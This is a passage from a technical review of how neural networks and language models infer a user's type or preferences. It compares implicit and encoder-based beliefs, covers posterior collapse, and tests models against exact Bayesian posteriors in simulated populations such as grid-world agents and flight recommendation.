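In the *implicit form*, the history goes into a sequence model and a prediction comes out. Whatever the model has inferred about the user stays in its activations. In the *explicit form*, a network called an encoder reads the history $D$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid D)$ over a user vector $z$, a short list of numbers that stands in for the user type. A second network, the decoder, predicts answers $y$ from $z$. Training usually minimizes

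$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid D)}\big[\log p(y \mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards good predictions. The second, weighted by $\beta$, pulls the belief about each user towards the prior $p(z)$, which is normally a standard Gaussian.

If $y$ consists of the same answers as $D$ and $\beta = 1$, this loss equals $-\log p(D)$ plus the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, so the best encoder for a given decoder outputs the posterior. With other values of $\beta$, the best encoder outputs a distribution proportional to $p(z)\,p(D \mid z)^{1/\beta}$, so halving $\beta$ has the same effect as counting every observation twice. In the running example, the correct probability of type B after two long choices is 0.925. With $\beta = 0.5$ the encoder would output 0.998, which is correct for four long choices, and with $\beta = 2$ it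 would output 0.636, which is correct for one.

This trade-off goes back at least to Liang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), who applied such models to recommendation in *Variational Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering*. Their encoder takes a user's clicks as an unordered list of items, and it replaces the separate parameters that each of millions of users would otherwise need. They started training with $\beta = 0$ and raised it slowly. The quality of the recommendations peaked and then fell as $\beta$ approached 1, so they kept the value at the peak. They argued that this did no harm because they wanted good rankings, not accurate probabilities. That argument would not hold for a system that needs an accurate measure of its uncertainty about a person.

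Many later systems encode some of a user's answers and predict *other* answers by the same user. This is closer to how people will use the system, but the learned belief $q$ need no longer match the posterior. If the decoder's rates are fixed at 0.1 and 0.7, with $\beta = 1$ and one held-out choice to predict, the belief that minimizes the loss after two long choices gives type B a probability of only 0.38. If the decoder can change as well, it may learn to read a summary of the history from $z$ and average over types itself. The spread of $q$ then depends on how much information the penalty allows $z$ to carry, and it needn't match the real uncertainty about the user.

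In *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this held-out version. They describe the ideal objective behind it as a design principle that they don't optimize exactly. Their method builds on LoRA, which adapts a language model by adding the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to its weights. They insert the user vector $z$ between the two matrices, so the change becomes $B\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\,A$. All users share $A$ and $B$, and each entry of $z$ scales one shared direction of change. Getting $z$ for a new user takes only a pass through the encoder. Chen and colleagues report that the method does particularly well when it has seen a single interaction.

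VISTA extends *variational preference learning*, a 2024 method that infers a hidden vector for each user from pairwise judgments and uses it to personalize a reward model. The encoder takes the statements a respondent chose and outputs a Gaussian over 32 numbers. The decoder scores the text of each possible answer, so it can handle statements absent from its training data. Another network turns the mean of the Gaussian into a vector that VISTA adds to the activations of a frozen language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the results for 73,288 held-out answers to the World Values Survey.

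| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 73% |
| Encoder and decoder, respondent's own vector | 78.9% |
| Encoder and decoder, another respondent's vector | 70.2% |
| Language model steered by the respondent's vector | 64.9% |
| Language model with the respondent's answers in its prompt | 62.3% |

The steered language model did 14 points worse than the decoder, although both started from the same vectors. This difference is bigger than the advantage of steering over the prompt, which Xu and colleagues emphasize. The steered model even did worse than always giving the most common answer. The encoder had clearly learned something about individuals, but most of it seems not to have reached the language model's answers.

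The belief was more useful for choosing questions. VISTA selects the question with the highest expected information about the answers to be predicted, and stops when all remaining questions would be much less informative than the first. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after an average of about 8 of 131 questions and achieved 93.5% of the improvement that the full questionnaire would have given. A standard adaptive test, which places each respondent on a single scale, achieved at most 42% with its own stopping rule.

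A simple enough model can hold an explicit belief about the user without an encoder. The method of Bose and colleagues learns how preferences go together from complete profiles of past users, then applies Bayes' rule in closed form after each answer from a new user. One version assumes a fixed number of user types, as in the running example, and another uses linear regression with about 12,000 parameters. After five questions, the regression version achieved on average 80.8% of the improvement that knowing the simulated user's full profile would have given, compared with 68.5% for an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions.

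That gap is weaker evidence for explicit beliefs than it might seem. Using the population's average preferences, without asking any questions, scored 75.5%, so the reinforcement learning run did worse than no personalization. It learned from a single reward at the end of each conversation, whereas the Bayesian method learned from a label for every preference. Better evidence comes from an ablation in which Bose and colleagues removed the learned correlations between preferences. Performance then stayed near the population-average score however many questions the system asked.

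### When the encoder ignores the user

The explicit form can fail completely through *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every user and the decoder predicts population averages. In the running example, the model would predict 0.22 for every user, regardless of their history.

The KL penalty can make this the best solution available. When a history is long enough to identify the user's type, passing the type to the decoder lowers the loss on one held-out choice by 0.209 bits but adds an average of 0.72 bits of KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, passing it on therefore improves the overall objective only if the loss covers at least four held-out choices per user. Even then, an untrained decoder can't yet use the vector, so the encoder may learn early in training to lower the penalty by leaving the type out, and never recover.

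Xu and colleagues trained their encoder 15 times with different settings, and it collapsed in six runs. The validation loss was about 0.5 in those six and at most about 0.05 in the other nine, so the collapse was easy to see. A weak penalty did not reliably prevent collapse, since one run with a weight of 0.03 collapsed and one with 0.21 did not. Xu and colleagues chose a vector of 32 numbers because none of the runs of that size collapsed, but there were only three.

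Xu and colleagues' main remedy is *swap-guided regularization*. For each respondent, they construct an imaginary one who gave the opposite answer to every two-way question, and they train the encoder to give the two opposite means and equal variances. This penalizes an encoder that gives everyone the same nonzero vector, but not one that gives everyone a vector of zeros, at least as they state the condition. The regularization therefore probably needs the other safeguards they used, such as raising the KL weight gradually and leaving a small amount of KL unpenalized.

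The mirror condition can also conflict with correct inference. In the running example, two long choices give type B a probability of 0.925, and two short choices give it 0.027. These beliefs aren't mirror images, because the types aren't equally common and a long choice is stronger evidence than a short one. Forcing them to be symmetrical would make the encoder respond to users, but by the wrong amount.

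The implicit form has no KL penalty, so nothing in its objective rewards ignoring the user.

### When a shared encoder fits individuals badly

A subtler fault is the *amortization gap*. The same encoder is used for the whole population, so its estimate for a particular user can be less accurate than one computed separately for that user. An encoder trained mostly on type A users might give type B a probability of 0.85 after two long choices, where Bayes' rule gives 0.925.

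To close the gap, Xu and colleagues start from the encoder's mean $\mu_0$ and adjust it with 100 gradient steps so that the decoder fits the user's observed answers better. A penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \mu - \mu_0 \rVert^2$ keeps the result close to $\mu_0$. They alternate this adjustment with retraining the decoder on the adjusted vectors. They don't test this remedy or the mirror condition separately, so it isn't clear how much either contributes.

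From a Bayesian point of view, the adjustment has the weakness of using the answers twice, first when the encoder produces $\mu_0$ and again in the gradient steps. A separate calculation would start from the population prior. In the running example, applying Bayes' rule to the same two long choices a second time would raise 0.925 to 0.998. The penalty limits this double counting but doesn't remove it. The steps also change only the mean, so the encoder's uncertainty estimate stays the same.

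It is uncertain how large the gap is in practice, but Agrawal and Domke give a reason not to worry too much. Their encoder processes each of a user's film ratings separately and pools the results, so it is order-invariant by construction. They compared it with fitting separate parameters for every user. With 2,500 training ratings, the two methods predicted held-out ratings equally well. With 18 million, the shared encoder was better by about 0.08 nats per held-out rating, even though the separate fits had trained for almost ten times as long as the encoder needed. Separate fits can't be worse in theory, but these hadn't finished converging, and the resulting shortfall was larger than any amortization gap.

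### What speaks for each form

The strongest argument for the implicit form is that the exact posterior predictive minimizes its loss, whatever shape the posterior has. VISTA, by contrast, passes only the mean of its Gaussian to the language model, so it can treat a user as certainly of one type while the evidence is still mixed. The implicit form also doesn't require the developer to choose a size for the user vector or a value for $\beta$, and it can learn from the order of events and from free text, which encoders that pool their inputs partly discard.

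The explicit form seems to need less data. Hämäläinen and colleagues trained several models on about 1,000 simulated users searching a computer menu, and tested how well each predicted a new user's next eye movement. After one observed search, their best encoder-based model was 95.3% accurate and a standard transformer was 92.2% accurate. Population averages gave 92.1%, and a predictor given the user's true parameters reached 97.0%. After nine searches, the encoder-based model reached 95.5% and the transformer 92.8%, so the transformer had barely learned to adapt. However, they didn't train the transformer with their own procedure, which divides each user's behaviour into a part to read and a part to predict, so some of the difference may come from the training rather than the form of the belief.

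An explicit belief is also easier to use for purposes other than prediction. A system can use it to calculate which question to ask next, and an overseer can inspect it directly, though its stated uncertainty needs checking first. It can also be reused. Xu and colleagues trained their encoder on the World Values Survey and applied it unchanged to PrimeX, where steering with each respondent's own vector gave 63.3% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for an average vector. The computation per query stays fixed as the history grows, whereas a prompt gets longer with every answer.

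None of these studies trained both forms on the same users by the same procedure, so there is little evidence about which is more accurate. If a developer has records of many thousands of people and needs only predictions, the implicit form is probably the better starting point, since it avoids collapse and the choice of $\beta$. If there are a thousand users, or the system has to decide what to ask, an explicit model as simple as the regression of Bose and colleagues is worth trying before anything larger.

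## Testing against exact answers in simulated populations

Nobody knows how common each type of real user is or exactly how each type behaves, so nobody can say what a network should have predicted for a particular person. Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating users. They choose a prior (how common each type is) and a likelihood (how each type behaves), simulate histories, and train a network on those histories alone. Because they know the prior and the likelihood, they can use Bayes' rule to calculate the *exact posterior* for each simulated user and compare the network's predictions with those the posterior gives.

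In the running example, a developer could simulate users in the 80/20 mix, train a network on histories of ten choices, and check its predictions on every history of up to nine choices. There are 1,023 of these histories but only 55 different right answers, because the right answer depends only on the numbers of long and short choices, not their order. If the network gives different predictions for two histories with the same numbers, at least one prediction is wrong.

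Comparing the network's predictions with exact answers is a much more sensitive check than comparing them with users' choices. Suppose the network predicts 0.60 after two long choices instead of the exact 0.655. Detecting that error from users' third choices, at two standard errors, would take about 300 users with this history, or nearly 3,000 users in all. Comparing the prediction with the exact answer takes one pass through the network. It also exposes errors that hardly affect the average loss, such as the 50/50 prior, which adds at most 0.28 bits of loss over a whole history.

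### Random agents in a grid world

Rabinowitz and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2018. Their network, ToMnet, observed simulated agents in 11-by-11 grids with randomly placed walls and objects. An agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay still. In the first experiment, each agent chose among these actions with its own fixed probabilities, regardless of its surroundings, so the user type was a list of five probabilities that sum to 1.

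The population prior was a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such lists:

$$P(p_1,\dots,p_5) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{5} p_k^{\,a-1}$$

The parameter $a$ determines how varied each agent's behaviour is. With $a = 0.01$, a typical agent does the same thing nearly every time, though the favourite action differs between agents. With $a = 3$, most agents spread their actions fairly evenly. For each value of $a$, Rabinowitz and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents and trained a separate network on them to predict an agent's first action in a new grid. The network's input was zero to ten of that agent's past actions, each from a different grid.

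The exact prediction is easy to derive for an agent that has repeated one action $n$ times. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of taking that action. Under the Dirichlet prior, the density of $p$ alone is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{4a-1}$. The agent repeats the action $n$ times with probability $p^n$, so the posterior density is proportional to $p^{n+a-1}(1-p)^{4a-1}$. This is a beta distribution, and its mean is the posterior predictive:

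$$P(\text{same action again} \mid n \text{ repeats}) = \frac{n+a}{n+5a}$$

The prior therefore has the same effect as $5a$ imaginary earlier observations, spread equally over the five actions. That is a twentieth of an observation when $a = 0.01$ and 15 observations when $a = 3$.

| Repeats observed | Prediction with $a = 0.01$ | Prediction with $a = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.250 |
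| 5 | 0.992 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.520 |

After one observed action, a near-certain prediction is justified in the first population, but the prediction should hardly change in the second. A network that ignored the population and copied the agent's record would give that action a probability of 1.0 in both.

Rabinowitz and colleagues plotted the networks' predictions after zero, one and five repeats of a single action against the exact curve, for a range of values of $a$. The networks approximated the exact answers, and those trained on more predictable agents became confident more quickly. They showed the match only in a plot and didn't give a measure of the remaining error. Because each history contained only one repeated action, the comparison couldn't have shown whether the order of actions affected the predictions.

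### Scoring a network on the wrong population

A good match could still leave doubt about whether a network had learned its population's prior or just a generally sensible way to predict. To find out, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested networks on agents from populations the networks hadn't trained on. A network that has learned a prior should do worse on these agents by a predictable amount. The table gives the average KL divergence, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), between an agent's true action probabilities and the predictions of an exact Bayesian predictor that has seen one action.

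| Predictor's prior | Agents with $a = 0.01$ | Agents with $a = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.01$ | 0.15 | 2.02 |
| $a = 3$ | 1.33 | 0.12 |

The error isn't zero even with the right prior, because one action doesn't fully reveal an agent's habits. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared their networks' errors with exact values of this kind and concluded that each network had learned an effective prior for the population it trained on.

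Testing a network on a different population from the one it was trained on also magnifies small errors. Suppose a network trained on $a = 0.01$ gives each of the four actions an agent hasn't yet taken a probability of 0.005, where the exact answer is 0.0095. On its own population this adds only about 0.007 nats to the average loss, because those agents rarely do anything new. Agents with $a = 3$ do something different 75% of the time, and on them the same error adds about 0.48 nats. A developer who can simulate one population can easily add this check by simulating a second.

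Another network was trained on a mixture of the two populations. This inference is harder because the network has to infer both what kind of agent it is observing and that agent's habits. In an equal mixture, the exact probability that an agent will repeat its first action is 0.61, halfway between 0.96 for the predictable kind and 0.25 for the other. If the agent does repeat it, the probability that it is the predictable kind rises from 50% to 79%, and the probability of a third repeat is 0.84. If its second action is different, the probability that it is the predictable kind falls to 5%, and each of the two observed actions has a probability of only 0.25 of coming next. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested their network after five past actions and found that it adjusted its inference to the kind of agent it was observing. The hierarchical models from marketing have the same structure.

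Rabinowitz and colleagues said that none of this should be surprising, given general results about meta-learning. The exact calculation only requires counting actions and adding a constant, which makes it one of the simplest cases of Bayesian inference. Their later experiments used agents with goals and provide less exact evidence. In one, a fifth of the agents were heavily penalized for each move and so usually went for the nearest object. After seeing an agent take a long route to an object, the network predicted that it would seek out the same object again. After seeing an agent take the nearest object, the network made a less confident prediction, since the agent might prefer that object or might just be avoiding the penalty for moving. That is the right pattern, but Rabinowitz and colleagues didn't compare the predictions with an exact posterior.

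### Recommending flights

Qiu and colleagues applied the method to language models in a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*. Their simulated users have a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four features of a flight: price, duration, number of stops and departure time. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. This gives $5^4 - 1 = 624$ users, excluding the one who is indifferent to all four features. Each user chooses the flight with the highest weighted sum of its features. Doubling all four weights doesn't change a user's choices, so the 624 users have at most 544 distinct patterns of choice.

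The Bayesian assistant starts with all 624 users equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently. It recommends the flight that scores best under the average of the remaining users' weights. After each of the five rounds, Qiu and colleagues tested the language models and the Bayesian assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling them which answers were right. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

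| Assistant | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models barely improved after the first round. Llama 3 70B was the clear exception, gaining 13 points compared with the Bayesian assistant's 23. But after five rounds it had only reached the accuracy that the Bayesian assistant had after one.

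The human figures come from 720 people, who each advised one of 48 simulated users. Qiu and colleagues scored these people's recommendations on the flights offered in the five rounds, not on the 100 new sets, so the comparison with the models is only approximate. People improved significantly over the five rounds but finished far below the Bayesian assistant. For at least one user, who cared mainly about leaving early, most of the advisers seem to have picked the cheapest flight. According to *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, Google Research's summary of the study, the untrained language models also often assumed that everyone wants the cheapest option.

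Qiu and colleagues tried to improve Gemma 2 9B's recommendations without further training by asking it to reason step by step, giving it the flights as plain numbers, and extending the interaction to 30 rounds. None of these made a significant difference. They also put the Bayesian assistant's own conclusions about the user into the prompt, and accuracy was still only 38%. So at least part of the model's difficulty was in using a description of the user's preferences to choose a flight.

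### Training on true choices or on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained the three smaller models, one from each family, on 6,240 five-round interactions, ten for each simulated user. They used two methods. In *oracle teaching*, the assistant in the training examples always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In *Bayesian teaching*, it recommended whatever the Bayesian assistant would recommend, which was often wrong in the early rounds. They computed the loss only on the assistant's responses.

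The table gives accuracy after round five. The last column concerns the beliefs that the models stated when asked.

| Model and training | Recommendations | Recommendations derived from stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, no extra training | 37% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B, true choices | 61% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 9B, assistant's guesses | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B, no extra training | 38% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, true choices | 62% | 66% |
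| Llama 3 8B, assistant's guesses | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no extra training | 37% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, true choices | 53% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, assistant's guesses | 68% | 36% |

Both kinds of training helped a lot, but in every family, models trained on the Bayesian assistant's sometimes mistaken guesses beat those trained on correct answers by 13 to 15 points. Models trained on the guesses also gave the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant around 80% of the time. Agreement is a useful measure alongside accuracy because the Bayesian assistant is wrong 19% of the time after five rounds, and a model that does the right inference should mostly make the same mistakes.

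Tsvilodub and colleagues retested the two Gemma models in 2026. The one trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the one trained on true choices. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either. When the model trained on guesses disagreed with the assistant, it tended to favor the assistant's second choice, giving it an average probability of 52%, compared with 17% for the last choice. For the model trained on true choices, the figures were 48% and 26%. Both models disagreed with the assistant mostly when the assistant was uncertain.

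Agreement on a single recommendation is still a coarse test, because it checks only which flight comes first. The comparison in the grid world checked the probabilities themselves.

Qiu and colleagues used the exact posterior to check how much a model learns from each choice. Some sets of flights are more informative than others. If two flights differ only in price, the user's choice shows directly whether they prefer low prices. With highly informative sets, the Bayesian assistant became almost perfect. Untrained Gemma did no better with informative sets than with uninformative ones. Both trained versions improved as the sets became more informative, but only up to a point, which was higher for the version trained on guesses. So even the better model seems to update too little when the evidence is very strong.

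### What the models state about the user

For the last column of the table, Qiu and colleagues asked each model to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, one feature at a time. They took the probability the model gave each rating and used the resulting beliefs in the Bayesian assistant's procedure for choosing a flight.

For Gemma and Llama, training on recommendations also improved the stated beliefs, even though the training examples never mentioned the user's weights. Here too, training on the assistant's guesses worked better than training on the true choices. Qwen shows that a model's stated beliefs can be a poor guide to its recommendations. Its recommendations improved from 37% to 68%, but its stated beliefs remained close to useless. Training only on stated preferences can produce the opposite gap. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma to report the assistant's most likely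 set of preferences, but not to recommend flights, its stated beliefs gave 79% accuracy and its direct recommendations only 55%. Training on both gave 79% and 78%.

These scores may understate how much the models have inferred about a user, because asking about each feature separately treats the four preferences as independent, while in the exact posterior they are usually dependent. For example, a user who picks a cheap, slow flight over an expensive, fast one may still care strongly about speed, but only if they also care strongly about a low price.

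### Hotels, shopping and real people

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models trained on flights with four features could apply what they had learned to other tasks. On flights with between two and eight features, the models kept most of their advantage over the untrained ones. On hotels, which had a different set of four features, Gemma's final accuracy was 37% without extra training, 53% after training on users' true flight choices, and 66% after training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses. The Bayesian assistant itself reached 81%. The better of the two trained models was about ten points less accurate on hotels than on flights.

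The shopping task used real products from 100 categories and simulated users who had goals such as buying a machine-washable shirt in a certain size. Qiu and colleagues couldn't build a Bayesian assistant for it because there were too many possible preferences to write down. They instead trained models directly on shopping interactions as a substitute for the exact answer, and Gemma reached 84%. Gemma reached 54% without extra training, 61% after flight training on true choices, and 73% after flight training on guesses. For Qwen, the advantage of guesses over true choices was smaller on this task and not statistically significant.

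In the test on real people, 500 participants rated their own preferences and then chose from five sets of flights. Their choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, which limits how well any assistant could do. Untrained models did surprisingly well, probably because most people want cheap flights and a model can score well by assuming this about everyone. Qiu and colleagues also scored the models on new sets of flights, using each person's stated preferences to determine the right answer. Untrained Gemma was the most accurate before it received any choices but got worse as it received more, and the model trained on the assistant's guesses ended up the most accurate. The untrained model seems to have started with a good prior for real people and then updated it badly.

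A posterior computed in a simulation is exact only for the population that the developer specified. When Qiu and colleagues made between 10% and 60% of the simulated users' choices deviate from their preferences, Gemma trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses did better than the assistant itself. The assistant's likelihood gives mistakes zero probability, so one odd choice can permanently rule out the user's true preferences. The result therefore doesn't mean that Gemma was better at Bayesian inference. An assistant whose likelihood allowed for the noise would be a fairer comparison.

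### Why wrong guesses teach better than right answers

Qiu and colleagues used Gemma to rule out two simple explanations for why a model learns better from an assistant that is often wrong than from a teacher that is always right. The first is that occasional errors stop the model from overfitting. But when they replaced 40% of the true choices with random wrong recommendations, final accuracy was 45%, compared with 61% for unaltered true choices. The second is that the assistant passed on a prior that happened to be right for this population. But a model trained on an assistant with a biased prior, the opposite of Gemma's own, still reached 66%. They tentatively concluded that the assistant's predictions help because they are probabilistically optimal.

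That doesn't explain why optimal predictions should be better training data than the truth. The training objective suggests an explanation, though it is an inference and not a finding of the study.

With unlimited data, a network trained on true choices would learn the posterior predictive, and the flight it rated most probable would be the best recommendation. A network trained on the assistant's guesses would learn to reproduce the assistant's recommendation. The two would nearly always be the same flight, but they can differ because the assistant goes by average preferences. If 60% of the remaining users slightly prefer one flight and 40% strongly prefer another, the average can favour the second flight, although the user is more likely to choose the first. So with unlimited data, training on true choices should give recommendations at least as accurate as training on the guesses, and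 the assistant's 81% isn't strictly the highest accuracy possible.

The advantage of the guesses must therefore come from the limits of actual training, and the most obvious candidate is noise in the labels. In the running example, the exact probability of a second long choice after one long choice is 0.482, so the best guess is that the user will choose a short answer. A network trained on true choices gets the label "short" for 51.8% of these users and "long" for 48.2%. It would need about 3,000 users with this history to establish, at two standard errors, that short is the better guess. A Bayesian teacher labels every one of these users "short", so a single example is enough to show which guess is better.

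The experiment with random errors supports this explanation. If a flight has a probability $p$ of being the user's choice, then with 40% random errors it appears as the label with probability $0.2 + 0.4p$. The flight with the highest $p$ is still the most common label, so with unlimited data the errors wouldn't change the recommendations. With the amount of training that Qiu and colleagues used, however, the errors lowered performance by 16 points.

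Qiu and colleagues mention that training on more examples brought no significant improvement. This is some evidence against harm from noisy labels, because extra data should reduce that harm. But the evidence is weak if they added examples only for the assistant's guesses, as they did with most of their other variations on the training.

The assistant in oracle teaching is also never wrong, so the training histories never show a user correcting it. At test time the model makes mistakes, and its history then contains many corrections of a kind it never saw in this training. Bayesian teaching includes many of them. The version with random errors included them too and still did badly, but its labels were also noisier, so its result can't separate the two explanations. A cleaner experiment would keep the Bayesian assistant's guesses in the history and use the user's true choice as the label for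 the next round.

### What single guesses do to the probabilities

Copying guesses also makes the network overconfident, which accuracy doesn't measure. The teacher's label is always its single best guess, so the network that predicts these labels best gives that guess a probability of 1, however close the decision was. After one long choice in the running example, it would be certain of a short answer, although nearly half of these users choose a long one. If it gave the short answer a probability of 0.99, its average log loss on these users' actual choices would be 2.22 nats, compared with 0.69 for the exact prediction. This too is an inference, and it describes the limit that training approaches.

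The measurements so far don't show that the flight models match the exact posterior predictive. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the Gemma model trained on guesses gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.74, and the one trained on true choices 0.72. They called both models more decisive than the Bayesian assistant, which averaged 0.46. But the 0.46 comes from a formula that turns the assistant's scores for the flights into probabilities, not from the posterior predictive. The assistant's recommendations were right 81% of the time, so if the assumed population is the true one, the exact probability of the recommended flight must also average 0.81, much higher than 0.46.

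It is fairer to compare each model's average probability with its own accuracy. The model trained on guesses was right 76% of the time in the original study, close to its average probability of 0.74. The model trained on true choices was right 61% of the time, well below its average of 0.72. So the model trained on true choices appears to be the overconfident one, the reverse of what we would expect from the argument about unlimited training. But these figures come from different test sets, and a model whose average probability matches its accuracy could still be overconfident in close decisions and underconfident in easy ones. Comparing each model's probabilities with the posterior predictive for each history would settle which model is overconfident.

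A better teacher could avoid the trade-off by using its probabilities as labels. In the running example, the label after one long choice would be "0.482 long, 0.518 short". These labels have the same average as true choices, so the best possible network would be the same, but the noise would be gone. The probabilities are the posterior predictive, which the Bayesian assistant could calculate by counting how many of the remaining users would choose each flight.

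### Newer models

All the models in the flight study date from 2024 and 2025, and there seem to be no published results on the same test for models from 2026. *Value of Information* (2026) reuses the flight task for a different purpose, with assistants that may ask the user a clarifying question. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tests 54 models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, on the implicit preferences of 42 real users, so there is no exact posterior to compare the models' answers with.

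*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence, though its test doesn't involve users. The test uses fictional worlds in which a model has to identify a protein from experimental results. Each world has invented terms and random probabilities, so a model can't rely on what it remembers from training. The paper gave every model the same prior and measured the KL divergence between the exact posterior and the probabilities the model reported. Without step-by-step reasoning, language models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close to the correct posterior even in worlds where it has no exact formula.

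The flight results for Gemini 1.5 Pro and its contemporaries are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do when they have time to reason. A current model with access to code could probably list all 624 users and rule them out one by one, if the prompt explained how users choose. But calculating from a stated prior is different from having learned the prior from many users' behaviour. The protein worlds test only the calculation. In the flight task, nobody tells the model how common each kind of user is or that users add up weighted features, and a deployed assistant usually lacks this information too.

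## Reading the belief out of a trained model

A network can match the exact predictions in a simulated population and still have the wrong posterior, because different posteriors can give the same prediction. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden type made of two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. If the weights describe how much a traveller values a low price and a short journey, and the traveller gives a score of 1 to a flight with one unit of each, then $w_1 + w_2$ is about 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior is centred on (0.5, 0.5), so the traveller probably cares about both. A "spike-and-slab" prior gives each weight a good chance of being exactly zero. Its posterior also averages (0.5, 0.5), but much of the probability is near (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the traveller probably cares about only one of the two.

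A cheap, slow flight scores $w_1 - w_2$, and the average prediction is 0 under both posteriors. With the Gaussian prior, the score is probably close to 0, while with the other prior it is probably close to 1 or −1. Comparing the full distributions of scores would reveal this difference, but comparing the averages would not. With two-way choices, even the full distribution doesn't help, because it is a single probability that depends only on the posterior average.

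Predictions about several choices together do contain the missing information. If $\theta$ is the user's long-run rate of choosing long answers and the choices are exchangeable, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid x_{1:n}) = P(\text{next two long} \mid x_{1:n}) - P(\text{next one long} \mid x_{1:n})^2$$

In the version of the running example with a type C, a network can predict 0.4 for a long choice in two ways. If it puts all its probability on C, it gives two long choices in a row a probability of 0.16, so the variance is 0. If it splits its probability evenly between A and B, it gives them 0.25, so the variance is 0.09. In the original example, after two long choices, the formula gives $0.655 \times 0.693 - 0.655^2 = 0.025$, which matches the epistemic variance calculated earlier. The probabilities of longer continuations reveal the rest of the posterior's shape.

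### Sampling the user's future

Aswadi and colleagues use *predictive Monte Carlo*, a technique that the statisticians Fortini and Petrone introduced in 2020. It needs only the network's predictions:

1. Start from a user's history, or from an empty one.
2. Sample the next choice from the network's prediction, add it to the history, and repeat this hundreds of times. The resulting continuation is called a *rollout*.
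3. Calculate the share of long choices in the completed record.
4. Repeat the whole process many times. The spread of the shares is the network's posterior, or its prior if the history was empty.

This works because the user type in de Finetti's theorem is the long-run frequency. Each sampled choice becomes evidence for the next prediction, so a rollout gradually settles on one type. In the running example, if a correct network generated 1,000 rollouts from a history of two long choices, about 925 would settle near 70% and about 75 near 10%. From an empty history, about 200 would settle near 70% and 800 near 10%. The user types would show up as two clusters, though nobody had labelled them. Sampling only the third choice a thousand times wouldn't reveal the types, because it would just give the 65.5% that the network had already predicted.

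Aswadi and colleagues tested the method on a small transformer trained on sequences of 511 ones and zeros. Each sequence had its own rate of ones, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After $k$ ones and $m$ zeros, the exact posterior for the rate is Beta$(1+k, 1+m)$. They gave the network 32 outcomes, 5 of them ones, so the exact posterior was Beta(6, 28), with a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. They then ran 1,000 rollouts of 450 steps each, or 450,000 predictions in total. The resulting distribution closely followed Beta(6, 28), and rollouts from an empty history closely followed the uniform prior. For this network, they show the agreement in plots but don't report a measure of the remaining error.

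Rollouts have to be long because the share in a finite record only estimates the long-run rate. With 450 steps, even a perfect network would give a standard deviation of 0.062 instead of 0.064. With 32 steps it would give 0.046, which would make the network look much more certain than it was. Long rollouts are a problem for models of users, whose histories are often short. The completed records in the test had 482 outcomes, which was within the length the network had trained on. A developer whose training histories contain 50 choices can't count on sensible predictions at step 400.

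The method also works for some data that isn't a simple list of choices. If each choice depends on the one before it, the tester estimates a table of transition probabilities, instead of a single frequency, from each rollout. If the network answers questions, the tester has to supply them. In a regression task, Aswadi and colleagues drew new inputs from the known distribution and used the network only to generate the responses. Someone testing a survey model would similarly need to choose the simulated respondent's questions.

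The method can detect things that ordinary comparisons miss. In one test, the recovered posterior showed the network changing from a memorizing prior to a generalizing one as the number of training tasks grew, but the network's predictions at the same history length did not show the change.

It can also give results that are hard to interpret. Aswadi and colleagues trained a regression network on only eight tasks and then gave it data from new tasks. The recovered posterior matched neither of the two posteriors they had calculated for comparison. The network might have had a third posterior, or its rollouts might not have met the conditions the method requires. For example, if a network's errors make its rollouts drift, the spread reflects those errors as well as uncertainty about the user. Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know which explanation is right, and that no practical test of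 the conditions exists yet.

Rollouts also require a network that predicts the user's behaviour. The training loss for the flight models covered only the assistant's recommendations, so they were not trained to predict a user's choices. Researchers have to identify these models' beliefs about a user by prompting them or examining their internal representations.

### Probing for a player's skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used a probe to look for a user type, here the player's skill, in the activations of a chess model. The model was trained only to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Its input never included players' skill ratings, but strong and weak players choose different moves, so an estimate of skill should improve its predictions.

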